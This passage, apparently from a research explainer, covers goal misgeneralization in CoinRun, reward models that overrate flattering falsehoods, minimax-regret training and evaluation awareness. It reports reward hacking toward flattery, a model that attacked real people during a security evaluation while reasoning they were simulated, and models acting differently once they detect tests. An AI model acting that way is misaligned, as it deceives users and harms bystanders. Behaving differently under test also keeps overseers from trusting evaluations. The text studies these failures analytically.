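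Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua extend the idea to a collection of requirements, each with its own loss, distribution of situations and limit on acceptable loss. Doing better than required on one cannot make up for failing another. A requirement about hazards can also count heavily in the evaluation even if hazards are rare on the road.

Developers train on some requirements and test on new ones drawn from the same population. Where the loss exceeds its limit, they square the excess, and they measure failure as the average of these squares over all the requirements. Losses and limits are between 0 and 1. Their simplest method needs 3,506 new requirements and 70,120 examples to estimate, to within 0.1 and with 95% confidence, how much worse a fixed model does on the whole population than on its training requirements.

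These numbers hold for models of any size or complexity, provided the requirements are drawn independently from a population that represents what people want. If nobody included the runner's goal in any form, the evaluation may miss it too.

### Does a network have a goal?

One could object that a network has only weights and outputs, and that "goal" is a loose description of its behaviour. Every policy is optimal for some reward, such as a reward for doing exactly what that policy does. Even the stumbler could be described as an agent whose goal is to stay put whenever a coin is on the ledge.

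The CoinRun network partly supports the objection. It has two parts, a policy that chooses actions and a critic that estimates future reward. Langosco and colleagues replaced the wall at the end of the level with one the character could pass through. The critic gave the highest value to positions just before the wall, but the policy continued through the wall all 114 times it got that far. The two parts had learned different proxies, so no single goal describes the whole network.

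Shah and colleagues answer the general objection by defining goals through behaviour. An agent can have a goal in this sense without representing it internally or wanting to pursue it, and several goals can fit the same behaviour. Attributing a goal to an agent is useful if it predicts what the agent will do in new situations. "Run to the wall" and "move right" both fitted the earlier CoinRun tests, but "move right" better predicted what the agent did when the wall was passable.

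This reply works only if researchers restrict the set of possible goals in advance, so that not every policy counts as goal-directed. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a good prior over goals is hard to define for complex environments and that the calculation quickly becomes infeasible. The equal-loss argument does not depend on resolving these problems, because the runner and the stumbler have the same intended loss in the ledge levels even though they behave differently, whatever one calls the difference.

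### Small reward error and large regret

The reward in CoinRun was correct, but developers of language models often have to learn the reward as well. They fit a reward model to human judgements of sample answers, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. As *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) notes, the reward model learns from one distribution of answers, but its errors matter most on the answers that the trained language model tends to produce.

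Suppose one in a thousand of the original model's answers is a flattering falsehood with true reward 0, and all the others have true reward 0.5. If the reward model scores the ordinary answers correctly but gives flattering falsehoods a reward of 1, its average error on the original answers is only 0.001.

A common training objective keeps the new policy close to the original. Its solution multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. A smaller β allows more change. Another method, best-of-N, draws N answers and returns the one with the highest learned reward. Regret is how far a policy's true reward falls short of the best possible policy's.

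| Policy | Share of flattering falsehoods | Average error of the learned reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.0005 |
| Trained with β = 0.1 | 13% | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Best of 1,000 answers | 63% | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Trained with β = 0.05 | 96% | 0.96 | 0.48 |

The reward model is the same in every row. Only the distribution of answers changes, and optimisation shifts it towards answers the reward model overrates.

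For a policy that maximises the learned reward, regret is at most the average reward error on its own answers plus the average error on the best policy's answers. The learned reward scores this policy at least as high as the best one, so its true reward can fall short only because of these two errors. A low average error on the original answers limits neither error unless the weights between the distributions are also small. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) gives a regret bound for best-of-N that grows with the largest error on any answer. In this example, the largest error is 1.

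*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats the problem as distribution shift and applies importance weighting. As the policy changes, the method repeatedly refits the reward model, giving more weight to examples the new policy would produce. It significantly outperformed the methods it was compared with on summarising text and chatbot answers.

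Importance weighting can only reweight examples that are in the sample. In the table's example, a sample of 1,000 labelled answers from the original model contains no flattering falsehood about 37% of the time, and then no choice of weights can reveal the error.

Such a policy fails for a different reason than one that has learned the wrong goal, although its competent flattery makes the two look alike. Once the coin moves, the runner earns little of the reward it was trained on, while the flattering policy earns a high learned reward and a low true one. Measuring both rewards distinguishes the two cases.

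### When training can exclude a wrong goal

Abdel Sadek and colleagues ask which training objectives allow goal misgeneralization. They call a level distinguishing if a policy can be best for the proxy goal but score far below the best possible return for the intended goal. In the simplified game, the distinguishing levels are the ones with ledges.

Their first theorem concerns ordinary training, which maximises average return on a fixed set of levels. Training is assumed to find a policy whose average return is within some tolerance of the best possible. If the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than that tolerance, then some policy is nearly optimal in training but pursues the proxy in deployment. For example, if 1% of the training levels had the coin on the ledge, the runner's training loss would be 0.01, but its target loss would still be 0.5. The theorem proves that training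 can produce such a policy, but not that it will.

The alternative is minimax regret, in which an adversary chooses the levels where the policy's regret is largest and training minimizes that regret. If the policy can see which level it is in, some policy is optimal on every level, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is 0. A policy within ε of that minimum therefore has regret at most ε on every mixture of levels, including the one in deployment. The runner has regret 1 on the ledge levels, so the adversary would choose those.

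This guarantee contains neither a divergence nor λ, but it requires a training environment that can produce every level the agent might meet later, with the correct reward in each. If no ledge level is available in training, then training cannot distinguish the runner from the seeker, as in the impossibility theorems.

In the experiments, agents trained on randomly sampled levels pursued the proxy until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of training in two of the grid worlds and 1% in the third. Methods with an adversary usually needed a smaller share. The most flexible adversary, given the exact regret, kept agents from pursuing the proxy at every positive share tested, down to 0.001%.

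However, when the same adversary had only an estimate of regret, it did worse than random sampling in a game about keys and chests. High returns are hard to achieve by chance in the game's distinguishing levels, so it is difficult to estimate how much better the agent could have done.

Even a very capable agent trained on correct feedback may not learn the intended goal. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) consider an AI trained to answer questions, including some about facts that its developers cannot observe. They compare an agent that reports what it believes with one that gives the answer the human evaluators would judge to be true. If the evaluators are always right in training, both agents get the same feedback, but they can give different answers later, when the evaluators are wrong.

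Friedl and colleagues prove that no training method based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce the honest agent. This holds even for agents that choose the best policy under every possible shift. The theorem does not establish how often training would produce an honest agent in practice, which may depend on what networks learn most easily.

### Models that recognise tests

Developers use tests to predict a model's behaviour in deployment, so the tests act as the source and deployment as the target. If the model can tell tests from deployment, the divergence between the two is large. This is an inference from the definition of the divergence, not a published theorem about AI evaluations.

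Suppose a model correctly identifies 80% of tests and mistakes 10% of deployment inputs for tests. A second model acts the same as the first when the first classifies an input as a test, and differently otherwise. The two disagree on 20% of tests and 90% of deployment inputs, so half the divergence is at least 0.7 for any class that contains both. The λ bound on the first model's deployment loss is therefore at least 0.7, however well it did in the tests. The bound cannot exclude worse behaviour in deployment, but it doesn't show that the model will behave worse.

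The 80% figure comes from tests by the UK AI Security Institute, reported in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 and quoted in IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*. The 10% is an assumption, and the result depends on it. If a model also mistook 80% of deployment inputs for tests, these judgments would add nothing to the divergence.

Such mistakes do happen. In a July 2026 security evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the situation was replayed in simulations, the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid reasons for thinking so.

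Newer models also act on the belief that they are being tested. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. A judge that used readings of the model's internal state concluded that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of automated audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema criticises the card for giving little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour.
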